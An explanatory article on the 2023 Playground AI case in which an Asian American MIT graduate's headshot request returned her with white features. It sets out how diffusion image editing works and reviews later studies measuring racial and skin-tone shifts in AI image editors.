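# Playground AI and Rona Wang's "professional" headshot: the 2023 case and the evidence on racial bias in AI image editing

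## What happened to Rona Wang's photo, and how Playground's founder replied

In July 2023, Rona Wang, an Asian American MIT graduate, uploaded a photo of herself to the image tool Playground AI and asked for a professional LinkedIn picture. The tool returned a picture of her with lighter skin and blue eyes. Wang posted it on Twitter, where it drew millions of views. Within three weeks, news outlets in the United States, Britain and Asia were reporting it as a case of racial bias in AI. Playground's founder, Suhail Doshi, first replied that the models behind the product could not follow such an instruction, and later said that one result proves nothing about bias.

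Users describe what they want from an image tool in a prompt, a line of ordinary text. In text-to-image generation, the model works only from the prompt. Wang was doing image-to-image editing, in which the model makes a new picture from both a prompt and an uploaded picture. This kind of editor can keep most of a photo and still change the person in it.

### Playground and the summer of AI headshots

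Wang was 24, had majored in mathematics and computer science, and was due to start a graduate programme at MIT that autumn. She had already written for MIT's website about her mixed feelings towards AI, and had been trying several portrait generators for her LinkedIn page, some of which gave her disjointed fingers or distorted features. These details come from The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more ‘professional.’*, the first press report on the case and still the fullest.

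Many other people were also making AI headshots, which had gone viral on TikTok. Michigan Public's *Young professionals are turning to AI to create headshots*, an NPR report from late August, describes how customers sent in up to a dozen photos of themselves, picked a style from samples, and received finished portraits. More than a dozen services offered this, and customers were attracted by the price and convenience. One law student's TikTok post about her AI headshots drew more than 50 million views, although she hired a photographer in the end. The portraits often had faults, including extra hands and badly drawn teeth and ears. Like Wang, some customers complained about how the AI had changed their appearance, citing washed-out complexions, curvier bodies and mangled Black hairstyles. NPR gave examples of these complaints but no counts.

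Playground launched on 31 December 2022 with an offer of 1,000 free AI images a day, according to *Playground AI*, its listing on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new software. Doshi had earlier co-founded the analytics company Mixpanel. In *The AI-First Graphics Editor*, a December 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast, he described most customers for AI graphics as hobbyists playing with something new.

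On 30 June 2023, two weeks before Wang's upload, Playground added a feature called Mixed Image Editing. Suhail Doshi's launch post, *Playground*, presented it as a way to combine real and synthetic images with photorealistic results. A visitor in mid-July could reasonably have taken the site for a photo editor. But when the company announced $40.8 million in funding, it acknowledged that image models "fail to make subtle edits to real images beyond a few simple tasks", and it listed instructing an AI to make subtle changes among its goals for the next ten years.

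### The prompt and the two pictures

On Friday 14 July Wang uploaded a selfie and typed: "Give the girl from the original photo a professional linkedin profile photo." The wording comes from Business Insider's *An Asian MIT student asked AI to turn an image of her* (2023). In several later headlines, this became a request to make her, or her headshot, "more professional", which is not quite what she typed. She asked for a type of picture, one that depends at least as much on clothes, lighting and background as on the face.

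The selfie showed Wang smiling, with black hair and brown eyes, in a red MIT sweatshirt. The new picture, which arrived within seconds, kept the sweatshirt and, as the British site JOE (2023) noted, the background. But it gave her pale, freckled skin, blue eyes and lighter hair, which NDTV's *Asian Student Asks AI For A 'Professional' Pic For LinkedIn* (2023) called dark blonde. In her essay *Colorless*, Wang (2024) added that the shape of her nose had changed and remarked that the tool had not even given her a blazer.

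Reports disagree about how close the result was to the original. The Boston Globe called it nearly identical to the selfie apart from Wang's appearance. PetaPixel's *Asian MIT Student Asks AI for a Pro Headshot, Gets Turned White* described a Caucasian girl with "a different profile to Wang", and the technology site Mezha.Media, retelling Business Insider's story, described a completely different person who did not resemble her. Most of the conflict comes from judging the face and the rest of the picture together. The edit kept the clothes and setting, and nobody disputes that it changed the features a lot. The reports also differ on whether the picture shows an altered Wang or a different woman in her sweatshirt. Wang has consistently described changes to her features, and her own account carries more weight than a second-hand one.

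### Doshi's replies on Twitter

Wang posted the two pictures that same day and said she had been "trying to get a linkedin profile photo with AI editing". About two hours later, Doshi replied that the models "aren't instructable like that" and would "pick any generic thing based on the prompt". He added that they were not smart enough. He offered to help her get a better result but warned that it took more effort than ChatGPT. He also said the company was "quite displeased with this" and hoped to solve it.

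In further tweets, Doshi wrote that Playground did not support AI photo avatars and "definitely can't preserve identity of a face" or restyle that face and fit it into another scene. Preserving identity means keeping the person in an edited photo recognisably the same, including their apparent race and skin tone. By Doshi's account, Wang had asked for something the tool could not do for anyone.

This is a credible explanation of why the request failed, and it agrees with what the company wrote in its funding post. But if a model produces something generic when it cannot follow an instruction, that doesn't explain why the generic professional in this picture was a white woman with blue eyes. Doshi's tweets did not address that question.

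Wang came close to making the same point a week later in an interview with the Massachusetts news site MassLive, which survives in a Stirm Group repost, *An Asian MIT grad asked AI to make her photo ‘professional’*. Some Twitter users had sided with Doshi. She granted that their point was fair, but argued that a consumer product should tell people how to get good results. That is hard to disagree with, since the launch two weeks earlier had advertised photorealistic editing. She also thought it was telling that a request for a professional photo had produced a blond white woman, since such women are a small share of the population. The result is a reason to suspect a skewed default, but it can't establish how often that default appears. Doshi raised this objection when The Boston Globe emailed him questions, asking whether a single roll could show that a die was loaded.

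Doshi also wrote to Wang privately to offer help. She replied that she was eager to learn more about the technology, but had heard nothing further by the Friday after her post.

### Wang's own view, and the press coverage

Wang's first reaction was amusement. She told The Boston Globe that the result was "kind of funny" and that she had wondered whether the tool thought she should become white to look more professional. She also found it somewhat offensive, but did not want to "jump to conclusions that this AI must be racist". She thought the picture might be a blip, with a white woman's features turning up at random, or that the model might have learned from photos in which most of the people on LinkedIn, or in "professional" scenes, were white.

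Her larger worry was that if a company used an AI tool to pick the most "professional" candidates, it might favour people who looked white. The Playground result is not direct evidence of this, since the tool was generating a picture and not ranking applicants, but her concern was about what such systems might associate with the word "professional". She told MassLive that the image made explicit something she had always felt was implicit for an aspiring professional in America.

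The Globe published its report in the week after Wang's post, and the tweet had passed 5 million views by the time of the MassLive interview. A second, larger round of coverage began on 31 July with Yahoo News, Futurism and Business Insider, and outlets in Britain, India and the Philippines followed within days. Most of these pieces reused the Globe's quotations and Doshi's tweets, but Business Insider had new remarks from Wang. She repeated that she had been amused, said she was glad the picture had started a larger conversation about who AI includes, and called racial bias "a recurring issue in AI tools". She had got no usable picture from any of these tools, so she would go without a new profile photo.

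In *An Asian Woman Asked AI to Improve Her Headshot*, Futurism writer Noor Al-Sibai contrasted Wang's early reluctance to call the AI racist with her later remark about recurring bias, and suggested that her views had shifted. The evidence for this is thin, because the first statement concerns a single program and the second concerns AI tools in general, so a person can hold both. Wang had also told the Globe at the outset that she "definitely" considered it a problem. At most, she changed how she weighed the two explanations, because she already leaned towards bias in the training data in the MassLive interview.

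Later in August, Wang told NPR that the tool made her skin paler, "took out the yellow undertones" and gave her big blue eyes.

By 2024 Wang put the views at six million. She wrote that she had posted the picture out of "sheer amusement", but it became a focus of the debate about the pace of AI development. Many people had told her it was proof of racism, and others had told her she wrote the prompt badly. She turned the experience into *Colorless*, a work of satirical fiction set in 2031 about people of colour who use AI and augmented reality to appear white in job interviews. It received an honorable mention in MIT's 2024 *Envisioning the Future of Computing Prize*.

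### Two database entries

Two public trackers of AI failures also list the case, but neither adds evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 593* describes the picture as "highlighting the racial bias in the training data of the program", but nobody had shown this. Wang had raised training data as one of two possibilities, Doshi had not discussed it, and the press reports do not name the model that made the picture, which anyone would need to know to check its training data. The entry is based only on the Globe's article and dates the incident to 21 July, a week after Wang's upload and post.

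The other tracker belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and software writes much of it. In the entry *AI Image Generator Alters Asian Student's Race in Headshot, Exposing Racial Bias*, the summary and the reasoning that classifies the case as an "AI incident" involving a violation of rights are both tagged "AI generated". According to a notice on the page, its contents should not be taken as the OECD's official views. The list of coverage helps date the second wave of press reports, but three of its sixteen articles are about Zoom's privacy terms, and another covers a survey on AI replacing manual workers.

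### What became of Playground

Doshi had said the company hoped to solve the problem. Playground published a good deal about its later models, but it appears never to have reported a fix, and there is no public sign that it tested its models for changes of race or skin tone in edited photos.

In December 2023 the company released Playground v2, a model it had trained from scratch. According to *Playground V2*, the model's download page on Hugging Face, users in the company's own study favoured its pictures 2.5 times as often as those of Stable Diffusion XL, an open model that Playground had previously offered. An improved version followed in February 2024. Li, Kamko and colleagues (2024), who included Doshi, aimed to reduce errors in human features. Their paper, *Playground v2.5*, reports better facial detail, eye shape, gaze and hair texture than Stable Diffusion XL. They showed users pairs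 of pictures made from the same prompt and asked which they preferred, and one of the studies used 200 prompts about people. These votes show whether a face looks good, but not whether it still looks like the person who uploaded a photo, because the comparisons involved no uploaded photos.

The next model came closer to addressing Doshi's complaint that the models were not smart enough. In *Playground v3*, Liu, Akhgari and colleagues (2024) described an image model they built around Llama 3, Meta's large language model, so that it would follow long, detailed prompts more closely. They wrote that short, simple prompts now produced varied results, including in ethnicity, and gave sample pictures as examples, but they did not count how often each group appeared. Their tests covered graphic design, prompt-following, lettering and general image quality. By then the company was moving away from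 portraits, having relaunched on 29 August 2024 as a design tool for t-shirts, logos, posters and memes (Product Hunt, *Playground*).

By September 2025, Playground's users could edit images by typing what they wanted to change, using Google's Nano Banana, ByteDance's Seedream or OpenAI's 4o. In the product's update notes, Playground (2025) promised "better image consistency" from Seedream but did not mention faces or race. On 5 December 2025, a new team that did not name itself announced in a post from Playground (2025) that it had completed its acquisition of the company about a month earlier and that the product would continue. The team thanked Doshi, by first name, and four of his colleagues from the previous team.

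## How an image editor can change a person's apparent race

In 2023, a common way to edit an uploaded photo with AI was to add random noise to it and have a model redraw it from a prompt. Playground probably made Wang's picture this way, although the model and settings do not appear in the published accounts. The method preserves large areas such as clothes better than small features such as eyes, and it works badly when the prompt is an instruction.

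### From photo to noise and back

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise step by step, guided by a prompt. To train one, developers add noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise. In text-to-image generation the model starts from pure noise, while in image-to-image editing it starts from the user's photo with noise mixed in. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of editing. The standard code for Stable Diffusion, an open model that Playground offered, used it too, according to Hugging Face's programming guide *Image-to-image*.

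The code first compresses the photo into a smaller grid of numbers, and then adds noise to the grid:

x(t) = α(t) · x(0) + σ(t) · z

Here x(0) is the compressed photo, and x(t) is the photo at noise level t, which runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost nothing but noise). The noise, z, is a grid of random numbers, each drawn separately from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. α(t) is the share of the photo that remains, and σ(t) is the amount of noise. In the variant that Stable Diffusion uses, α² + σ² = 1, so when α is 0.28, σ is 0.96. The edit strength, a setting between 0 and 1, determines the noise level the photo reaches before the model starts to redraw it.

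The model then removes the noise in steps. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the code combines the two predictions:

ê = e(x(t), ∅) + s · [e(x(t), c) − e(x(t), ∅)]

In this formula, e is the model's prediction of the noise in x(t), c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt, s is the guidance scale, and ê is the combined prediction that the code uses to clean the picture. At s = 1, the empty-prompt terms cancel, leaving only the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Hugging Face's code set s to 7.5 by default, which multiplies the difference the prompt makes by 7.5. After the last step, a decoder turns the grid back into a full-size picture.

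*InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) explains that guidance makes pictures match their prompts better but also makes them less varied. If pictures captioned "professional" show white people more often than other pictures do, a high guidance scale should exaggerate that difference. This follows from the formula, but measuring the size of the effect would take an experiment.

### Why the sweatshirt stayed and the face changed

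With 50 steps and an edit strength of 0.8, both defaults in Hugging Face's code, the photo receives 40 steps' worth of noise and the model removes it over 40 steps (actually 41, because the code adds one). McCormick, in *How img2img Diffusion Works*, tried this on a photo of the rock musician Gene Simmons. After 40 steps of noise, he could no longer see the original, though it still influenced the result. After 25 steps, he could just begin to make it out. Even at a strength of 1.0, where the model is supposed to ignore the upload almost entirely, he found that the sky in another picture kept roughly its original shape and position.

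Meng and colleagues describe noise as smoothing away unwanted detail while preserving the overall structure. Large features survive because the noise varies randomly from one grid cell to the next, so it largely averages out over a big area. Suppose the sweatshirt fills 1,600 cells and an iris fills one, and the colour of each is a signal of size 1. With the values above, each signal shrinks to 0.28 and the noise in a single cell is 0.96. Averaging over the sweatshirt's 1,600 cells divides the noise by 40, the square root of 1,600, leaving 0.024. The red of the sweatshirt is then almost 12 times as strong as the noise, while the brown of the iris is less than a third as strong. These cell counts are invented, but any selfie has a similar imbalance between clothes and eyes.

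Skin is a less obvious case because a face is also a fairly large patch of colour. Another guide, Replicate's *Image to image (img2img) with Stable Diffusion*, says that the original colours "will be preserved". But two skin tones differ much less than red and grey do. If the difference is a tenth as large and the face fills 400 cells, the signal that separates the two tones is 0.028, while the averaged noise is 0.048. A particular skin tone might therefore be lost even though a red sweatshirt would keep its colour.

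This fits most of what happened to Wang's photo. The sweatshirt and background stayed, and the changes were mostly small features or slight shifts of colour. Inquirer Technology's *AI photo editor turns Asian into white woman* lists dimples and thinner lips along with the blue eyes. Her black hair fits less well. It was a large dark area that should have left a clear trace in the noise, but it came out lighter. The prompt may have shifted the colour away from the original over many steps, or the tool may have worked differently from the standard code.

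### One setting for the whole picture

Meng and colleagues measured the effect of raising the edit strength. They used their method to turn rough paintings made of coloured strokes into realistic scenes. They judged realism by comparing the statistics of the results with those of real photos, and faithfulness by adding up the squared differences between each result and its source painting. More noise made the pictures more realistic but less faithful, and they found that starting points between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs.

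Users of Stable Diffusion often used higher values. Replicate recommended 0.5 to 0.75, and Hugging Face's default was 0.8. A second guide, Hugging Face's *Text-guided image-to-image generation*, warned that values near 1.0 produce images "not semantically consistent with the input". The values are only roughly comparable across models, because the same setting can add different amounts of noise.

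Unlike a rough painting, a selfie is already realistic, so the only reason to add noise is to change something, such as the clothes or the background. Turning a red sweatshirt into a blazer takes enough noise to hide a large block of colour, and less noise than that already erases the eyes and the shape of the nose. Lowering the strength protects the face but also keeps the sweatshirt. Wang's edited photo kept her sweatshirt but gave her someone else's features. A measure of faithfulness like the one in *SDEdit* would barely reflect this change, since it counts every pixel equally and the eyes take up very few.

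Meng and colleagues describe a version of their method that avoids this by keeping marked areas of the image the same. An editor could use it to redraw the clothes and leave the face alone, but the user or another program would have to mark the face first.

Playground's users had a setting of this kind, but raising it may have reduced the amount of change. A user on Hugging Face's forum, innat, listed "Input-Image-Strength" and "Prompt-Guidance" among the controls without explaining which way they worked. According to CapCut's *Playground Image Generator* (2025), a higher value kept the result "closer to your plan" and a lower one let the tool be more imaginative. *How to Use IMG2IMG to control the layout of a design*, from the design site Font Bundles, says that higher values on its own slider of the same name stay closer to the upload. So a high image strength on Playground probably meant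 a low edit strength. The evidence is weak, because CapCut is a competitor, its page appeared two years after Wang's upload, and "your plan" could mean the prompt. If this reading is right, a user who raised the slider expecting a more thorough makeover would have got less change.

### What "not instructable" means

Stable Diffusion learned from pictures paired with captions, so it handles a prompt as a description of the finished picture. Wang typed an instruction instead, and in this kind of editing nothing links the words "the girl from the original photo" to the photo she uploaded. The photo reaches the model only as a faint pattern under the noise. The prompt works as a loose caption, and its main content is "girl", "professional", "linkedin" and "profile photo". None of these words specifies an eye colour, a skin tone or the shape of a nose, so the model fills in those features from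 what tended to appear with such words in its training pictures.

Brooks and colleagues found the same two weaknesses when they tested SDEdit with Stable Diffusion. The method needed a full description of the desired picture instead of an instruction, and it preserved identity poorly, especially when the change was large. This supports Doshi's claim that the models could not follow a request like Wang's.

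A better prompt for such a model would have been something like "studio headshot of a young Asian woman with black hair and brown eyes, wearing a navy blazer". That would probably have kept Wang's apparent race, though not her face. But she would have had to state her race to keep it. A white woman with blue eyes who typed Wang's original prompt could also have received a stranger's face, but if the model's default looked like the one Wang got, her apparent race would not have changed. The same technical failure can therefore harm some users more than others.

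Doshi's explanation also leaves open how often the default is white. Suppose one model produces a white woman 20% of the time and another does so 95% of the time. Both are equally bad at following the instruction, but only the second has a strong racial default. Because the noise is random, Wang's picture could have come from either.

### Models that do take instructions

Another kind of image editor already existed when Wang uploaded her photo. Brooks and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had developed InstructPix2Pix, which they trained to edit pictures by following instructions. For training, they needed examples of pictures before and after an edit, along with the instruction for each edit. Hardly any such collections existed, so they made their own.

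The researchers first wrote an editing instruction and a new caption for each of 700 existing picture captions. They used these examples to train the language model GPT-3 to write more. Given "photograph of a girl riding a horse", it could produce the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and a matching new caption. The final set had 454,445 examples. The researchers then used Stable Diffusion to make a picture for each caption, with an added technique to keep the two pictures in a pair alike. They generated 100 candidate pairs of pictures for each pair of captions and used an automatic filter to keep those in which the change in the picture matched the change in the text.

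The model also differs from SDEdit in receiving a noise-free copy of the upload at every step, so it can still copy the eye colour. It has separate guidance scales for the photo and the instruction, which lets a user ask for a strong edit and still keep the result close to the original. For edits of similar size, its results stayed closer to the input than SDEdit's. Brooks and colleagues measured this with a general image-similarity score, which does not test whether a face is still the same person's.

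They also wrote that their model can make excessive changes, and that it may inherit biases from the data and models behind it "or introduce other biases". In their example, the model edited one photo of people to make them look like flight attendants and then like doctors, and the results reflected a correlation between profession and gender. Stable Diffusion had generated the training pictures, so its associations came with them. Training a model on instructions helps with the problem Doshi described, but it doesn't remove the associations attached to a word like "professional".

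Playground let users edit images by typing instructions well before Wang tried the site. On 24 January 2023 the company announced "a way to instruct an AI to synthesize spectacular yet subtle edits", with "Make it a ferrari" as an example. Leow (2023), in *Web AI Image Editor Lets You Quickly Retouch Photos With Just Text*, written for the design site DesignTAXI, described users uploading a picture and typing requests such as "add sunglasses", with a setting for "instruction strength". Why Try AI's *InstructPix2Pix*, a how-to article from the same period, said the feature used the InstructPix2Pix model and told readers to type into a box labelled "Edit Instruction". The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote only that Playground seemed to have made the model available.

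When DesignTAXI asked Playground's instruction feature to give a male model ice cream, it returned a woman in a pink shirt. Leow took this as a sign of bias in Stable Diffusion, which is plausible, but one result isn't enough to tell whether such requests regularly change a person's gender. It does show that the feature could change a person's apparent gender when the user had asked only for an object.

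The January announcement also makes Doshi's reply look less complete, because Playground had invited people to type instructions, as Wang did. He may have meant that the models could handle small requests, such as adding a moustache, but not a new profile photo. Wang may have used a part of the site that only matched captions, or the company may have withdrawn the instruction feature by July.

### Which method Wang used

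According to an early description on Product Hunt, Playground offered OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, and its own filters. The forum user innat thought the filters strongly affected the pictures but could not tell how they worked. Wang could have used any of several combinations of these models and filters.

The most likely method is ordinary image-to-image editing with a model that matches images to captions. Doshi's remark about picking something generic from the prompt fits that method well, as does a result that keeps the clothes and replaces the face. The close match in the background suggests an edit strength well below the maximum. InstructPix2Pix is less likely because it works from a clean copy of the photo, but it remains possible given the ice cream test. A mask over the face would also explain the intact sweatshirt, although Wang never mentioned using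 one.

Knowing Wang's settings would narrow down why the edit changed her appearance. Anyone with access to the same software could use the same model, filter, edit strength, guidance scale and seed (the number that fixes the random noise) to repeat her edit, then remove "professional" from the prompt and see whether her eyes stayed brown.

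## Was it one unlucky result? Repeated trials and controlled experiments

"If I roll a dice just once and get the number 1," Doshi wrote to The Boston Globe, does that mean it will always come up 1, or that someone trained it to? It means neither, and one picture likewise cannot show how often a tool does something. Most people also saw Wang's picture only because it was striking enough to spread. Suppose 1,000 Asian users upload selfies to a tool that whitens one face in ten. About 100 get a picture like Wang's, one of those goes viral, and nobody posts the 900 dull results, so the headline is the same as it would be if the tool whitened faces much more often.

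But a fair die should land on 1 a sixth of the time, whereas an editor asked for "the girl from the original photo" should almost never change her race. Even one such change is a fault, as Doshi more or less conceded when he said the tool couldn't preserve a face. Repeated trials are needed to tell whether the fault affects some groups more than others.

Even one result carries some information. Suppose an unbiased tool whitens an Asian face in 10% of runs and a biased one does so in 60% (both rates are invented). A single whitened picture is then six times as likely with the biased tool as with the unbiased one. The chance of getting three whitened faces in four runs is 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.3456 with the biased tool and 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0036 with the unbiased one, a ratio of 96 to 1. Someone who initially gave the tool a 10% chance of being biased would raise that to 40% after the single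 picture, or 91% after the four runs. These odds hold only if the person counts every run, so they don't apply to a picture that reached them because it was shocking.

### Rolling again on Playground

Dan Luu, a Vietnamese American blogger, responded to Doshi's question by looking at more of Playground's output. In *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, written about a year after Wang's post, Luu describes uploading his profile photo with her prompt, changing only "girl" to "man". The tool usually made him white, and sometimes made him lighter-skinned but ethnically ambiguous. He published eight of the results. In the first four, three men looked very European and one was hard to place. None of the other four looked East Asian or Southeast Asian.

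That photo was from winter, when his skin was light. When he tried a summer photo in which he was tanned, the tool generally gave him a South Asian or African face and occasionally a Chinese one, but never a Vietnamese one. Of the four results he showed, three looked South Asian and one looked Black.

The tanned photo shows that Playground did not turn everybody white, which was the simplest version of the complaint. It also counts against the idea that the tool ignored the upload and drew a stock face from the prompt, because then both photos should have produced the same mix of faces. The model seems to have kept the rough skin tone but lost the facial features, then supplied features it associated with that tone. For light skin, it usually supplied European features, though Korean or Japanese ones were also possible.

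Luu also reports a test by Rob Ricci, who asked for a "linkedin profile picture" of professors in various subjects. For computer science, philosophy, chemistry, biology, veterinary science, nursing and gender studies, he got 28 people, perhaps one or two of whom were not white. The pictures for "Chinese history" were wildly stereotypical. If 26 of the 28 were white, the 95% confidence interval for the white share is about 76% to 99%, so chance is a poor explanation for the imbalance. These prompts described a professor rather than a person in a photo, so they show the model's default when it has no face to preserve. "Professor" may affect that default differently from "professional".

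These trials make it unlikely that Wang's picture was a fluke, but they are small and informal. Luu judged the faces by eye, tested two photos of one man, and did not say how many runs he made or with what settings. He also did not test a white face for comparison, so his trials do not show whether white users kept their apparent race.

### Stable Diffusion on Black and White faces

The first controlled test of this kind of editing came out within months of Wang's post. In *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*, Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the standard Hugging Face code and its default guidance scale. They selected photos from a research collection, 25 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and edited each photo to show the person as a doctor, a CEO, a dishwasher and a fast-food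 worker. They made each edit at strengths of 0.6, 0.8 (the default) and 1.0 (the maximum).

To measure skin tone they used the Individual Typology Angle (ITA), which dermatologists calculate from colour:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* measures lightness from 0 to 100, and b* measures how yellow the colour is. A higher ITA means lighter skin. A colour with L* of 65 and b* of 17 has an ITA of about 41, and one with L* of 45 and b* of 16 has an ITA of about −17. These are close to the values for the White and Black men in the test, respectively. Brighter lighting also raises L*, so ITA can't fully separate lighter skin from better lighting. Saravanan and colleagues blended each set of pictures into one average face and measured its ITA. The averages for the doctor and CEO edits changed as follows.

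| Group | ITA of originals | Change at 0.6 | Change at 0.8 | Change at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | −15.7 | +1.7 | +8.6 | +37.4 |
| Black men | −17.7 | +0.6 | +6.1 | +35.6 |
| White women | 39.4 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −1.7 |
| White men | 41.9 | −1.2 | −6.0 | −1.4 |

At a strength of 1.0, very little of the original photo is left, and few people would call the result an edit of their selfie. The large changes at that strength are better read as a measurement of the model's default doctor or CEO. That default's skin tone was evidently close to that of the White faces, since they barely changed. The default also depended on the job. When the model edited faces into dishwashers and fast-food workers at the same strength, Black faces became 20 to 24 points lighter and White faces became 8 to 9 points darker.

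At the default strength, which most users would have had, the effect was weak. Black faces moved roughly 10 to 16% of the way toward the White ones, and the White faces moved the other way. A second set of faces, which the researchers generated with Stable Diffusion itself, gave mixed results. The Black doctors and CEOs came out lighter than the originals at 0.6 but very slightly darker at 0.8. Some of those generated photos were murky to begin with, which makes their skin tone hard to measure.

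Skin tone also changed less than other parts of a person's identity. At 0.8, an automatic classifier labeled 48% of the White women and 42% of the Black women as men after the tool edited them into doctors and CEOs. Average skin tone can therefore stay fairly steady even when the tool changes many people's apparent gender.

Saravanan and colleagues tested no Asian faces, so they could not directly check what happened to Rona Wang. *New Job, New Gender?* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used 54 photos, 18 of East Asian people and the rest split evenly between Black and white people. The researchers ran every photo through six tools with 228 prompts about jobs, personalities, objects and activities, and measured how skin brightness changed. Their main results average over all the photos, so the results for East Asian faces can't be separated out.

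Their results for InstructPix2Pix bear on Doshi's defence, because that model was built to take instructions. It had the lowest overall bias score of the six tools, but the largest skin-tone shifts for job prompts. A job title in the prompt could change skin tone a lot in either direction. "CEO" made faces lighter by an average of 24 levels of grey, compared with a difference of 30 between the white and Black people in the original photos. "Taxi driver" made them darker by 32 levels and "bartender" by 44. Across the tools, the shifts did not consistently follow the prestige of the job, since "plumber" lightened faces most in DALL-E 2 and "doctor" darkened them most in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

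### Editors that follow instructions

Those models are now old. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), Seo, Hong and colleagues tested FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, three recent instruction-following editors. They used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each editor applied 20 prompts to every portrait, producing 5,040 images.

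None of the prompts mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Half described jobs. The closest to Wang's request was to present the person as a senior executive, "conveying authority and professionalism through formal business attire". The other half covered topics such as disability, ageing and poverty. Two AI models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each edited picture with the original and scored the changes from 1 to 5.

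Depending on the editor, between 62% and 71% of the pictures had lighter skin than the original. The rate was 72 to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. Lightening was common for every group, perhaps partly because editors tend to brighten portraits, and the rate for East Asian faces was only ten percentage points higher than for White faces.

Changes of apparent race were less common and much less evenly spread. The table shows the percentage of pictures that scored 3 or more for race change, meaning anything from an ambiguous shift to a complete one.

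| Person in the original | Average of the three | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 13.8 | 8.8 | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| Latino | 13.7 | 14.2 | 11.7 | 15.1 |
| Middle Eastern | 13.3 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| Black | 12.8 | 6.7 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 11.6 | 15.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| East Asian | 5.6 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| White | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

On average, the editors changed the apparent race of East Asian people more than five times as often as that of White people, who were the least affected group in every column. The White rate is also evidence against the point about the die, because it shows that an editor can make these same edits without changing a person's apparent race about 99 times in 100.

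Seo and colleagues then had 30 people rate 500 of the pictures, with three raters for each. The human ratings showed much less lightening than the AI models' ratings of the same pictures. On a scale where 3 means no change, the human averages for the three editors ranged from 3.18 to 3.22, about a third of the shift in the AI models' averages, which ranged from 3.46 to 3.64. The human ratings of skin-tone change still differed significantly between racial groups, and the average human scores for race change were close to the AI models' scores. So the ranking of the groups is more trustworthy than the headline percentages for lightening.

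The 5,040 pictures also came from a small set of portraits, only 12 per group, so a few unusual portraits could move a group's rate by several points. Each editor made one picture per portrait and prompt, with a fixed seed. Seo and colleagues present the test as an audit under controlled conditions and do not claim to know how often this happens to ordinary users.

Doshi's explanation can account for only part of this. He was probably right that his models' inability to follow instructions caused the change to Wang's face. But even the editors that do follow instructions preserved some people's race less well than others'. FLUX.2-dev mostly or fully carried out 92% of the edits, according to the AI models that scored them, and had the most race changes. Step1X-Edit carried out only 74% and had the fewest. An edit can follow the instruction and still change the person, as when a Black woman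 in her thirties was given the requested executive portrait but with lighter skin and different hair.

The newer rates are far below what Luu saw on Playground. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but better editors have probably made Wang's experience less common. The gap between groups remains, and the experiment does not identify the cause, which could lie in the training pictures, the later tuning or the way the editors build a picture.

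### Describing the face in the prompt

If an editor fills in details the user leaves out, one remedy is to specify more of them. Seo and colleagues had Gemini describe each face under seven headings: skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features such as glasses. They put the description before the original prompt and reran 500 of the edits. The descriptions used no racial labels. One was an instruction to keep a woman's "deep brown skin with warm undertones", round face and braided hair.

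For FLUX.2-dev, the reported race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people, 0.88 for Southeast Asian people, 0.56 for East Asian people and 0.06 for White people. These falls look too large. The editor's average score before the change was 1.62 and the score can't go below 1, so the average fall can't be more than 0.62, but the reported falls average 0.87 across the seven groups. They may come from a subset of badly affected pictures, although the paper doesn't describe one. The evidence that the score fell is stronger than the evidence for how much, since human raters also saw less change in people's appearance when the prompt described the face.

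The descriptions lowered edit success by an average of 0.43 points on the five-point scale, presumably because an editor that preserves more of the original changes less overall. The work of writing them also falls mostly on people who aren't White, since White users gain almost nothing from a description. Seo and colleagues conclude that developers should make editors preserve a person's appearance unless the user asks otherwise.

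Telling the tool to keep the person's race is less reliable. Wenxuan Wang and colleagues added an instruction to maintain the person's gender, race and age, then reran the edits with the job words that had caused the largest shifts. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the skin-tone shifts almost disappeared. In InstructPix2Pix, the worst lightening shrank by about three-quarters, but the worst darkening increased.

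### Closed commercial editors

Seo and colleagues used only editors that anyone can download, but many people edit their photos with closed products such as Google's Nano Banana. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) tested Nano Banana, two other closed editors (FLUX.1 Kontext Pro and SeedEdit 3.0) and three open ones. They made about a million pictures of celebrities by applying four edits in a row, such as a new hair colour, a hat or a turn of the head. After each edit, they used face-recognition software to measure how closely the picture still resembled the celebrity.

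On the photos with skin-tone labels, Nano Banana's pictures lost an average of 22% of their resemblance to the original over the four edits. The open FLUX.1-dev lost 84%, which amounts to replacing the person. It was also the only editor with a skin-tone gap in every type of edit, and dark-skinned people always fared worst. For the three closed editors, the gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned people never reached 3 percentage points, Nair and colleagues' threshold for prominent bias. This is the best evidence so far that a commercial editor can preserve faces about equally well across skin tones.

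The results for unrequested changes are less reassuring. The six editors made about 25 of these changes for every 100 instructions, most often to photos of dark-skinned men. Typical examples were straight or brown hair after a request for a bob cut. The software that counted the changes tracked hair, beards, hats, glasses and head position, so it would have missed a change of skin tone or eye colour. The photos were labelled only as light-skinned or dark-skinned, with no separate Asian group. A request for a hat also has none of the associations of "professional". Celebrities' appearance may be easier to preserve, too, if the models were trained on many pictures of them.

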